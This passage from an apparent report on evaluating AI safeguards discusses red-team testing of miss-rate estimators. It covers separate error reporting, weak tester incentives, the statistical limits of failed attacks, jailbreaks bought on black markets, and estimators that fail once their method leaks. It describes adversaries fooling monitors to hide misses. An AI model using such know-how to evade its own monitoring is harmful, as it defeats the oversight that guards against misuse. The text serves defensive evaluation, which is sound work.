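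The developer should report the three results separately. If an estimated miss rate were off by 2 percentage points on natural shifts, 15 under attacks on the model and 60 under attacks on the estimator, the average of about 26 points would overstate the first two errors and understate the third. Developers also have an incentive to hire weak testers. To counter this, Clymer and colleagues suggest paying testers bonuses for success and excluding anyone who owns equity in the company. The UK's AI Security Institute recommends in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that third parties gather or assess the evidence, and that developers repeat their assessments regularly after deployment.

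#### Are testers too weak?

There are many more real adversaries than paid testers, and they may have more time, more skill and fewer scruples. If 20 testers try to fool an estimator and all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar people could succeed. But if one person in 100 could succeed, there would still be an 82% chance that all 20 testers would fail. A group of 1,000 misusers would then include about ten people who could succeed, and any of them could share the method with everyone else.

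Clymer and colleagues partly answer this objection by limiting their claim to novices and hiring testers who are more skilled than novices. They also let testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. When it would be illegal for testers to try a strategy, experts estimate how well it would work. These measures don't do much to address the objection for a well-funded group that has months to prepare.

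A successful attack by the testers is much more informative than a failed one. If 40 hours of work lets them hide 2,000 misses a week, stronger adversaries can probably do so too, and the developer must drop any claim that relies on the estimate staying accurate under attack. If the testers fail, the developer can report only that this team, with this knowledge and budget, did not succeed.

Weak testers can also help a developer choose between estimators. Two methods may look equally accurate on natural shifts, but testers may need ten hours to fool one and 200 to fool the other. If an estimator does well only until testers learn how it works, its accuracy depends on secrecy, and the developer should stop relying on it once the method leaks.
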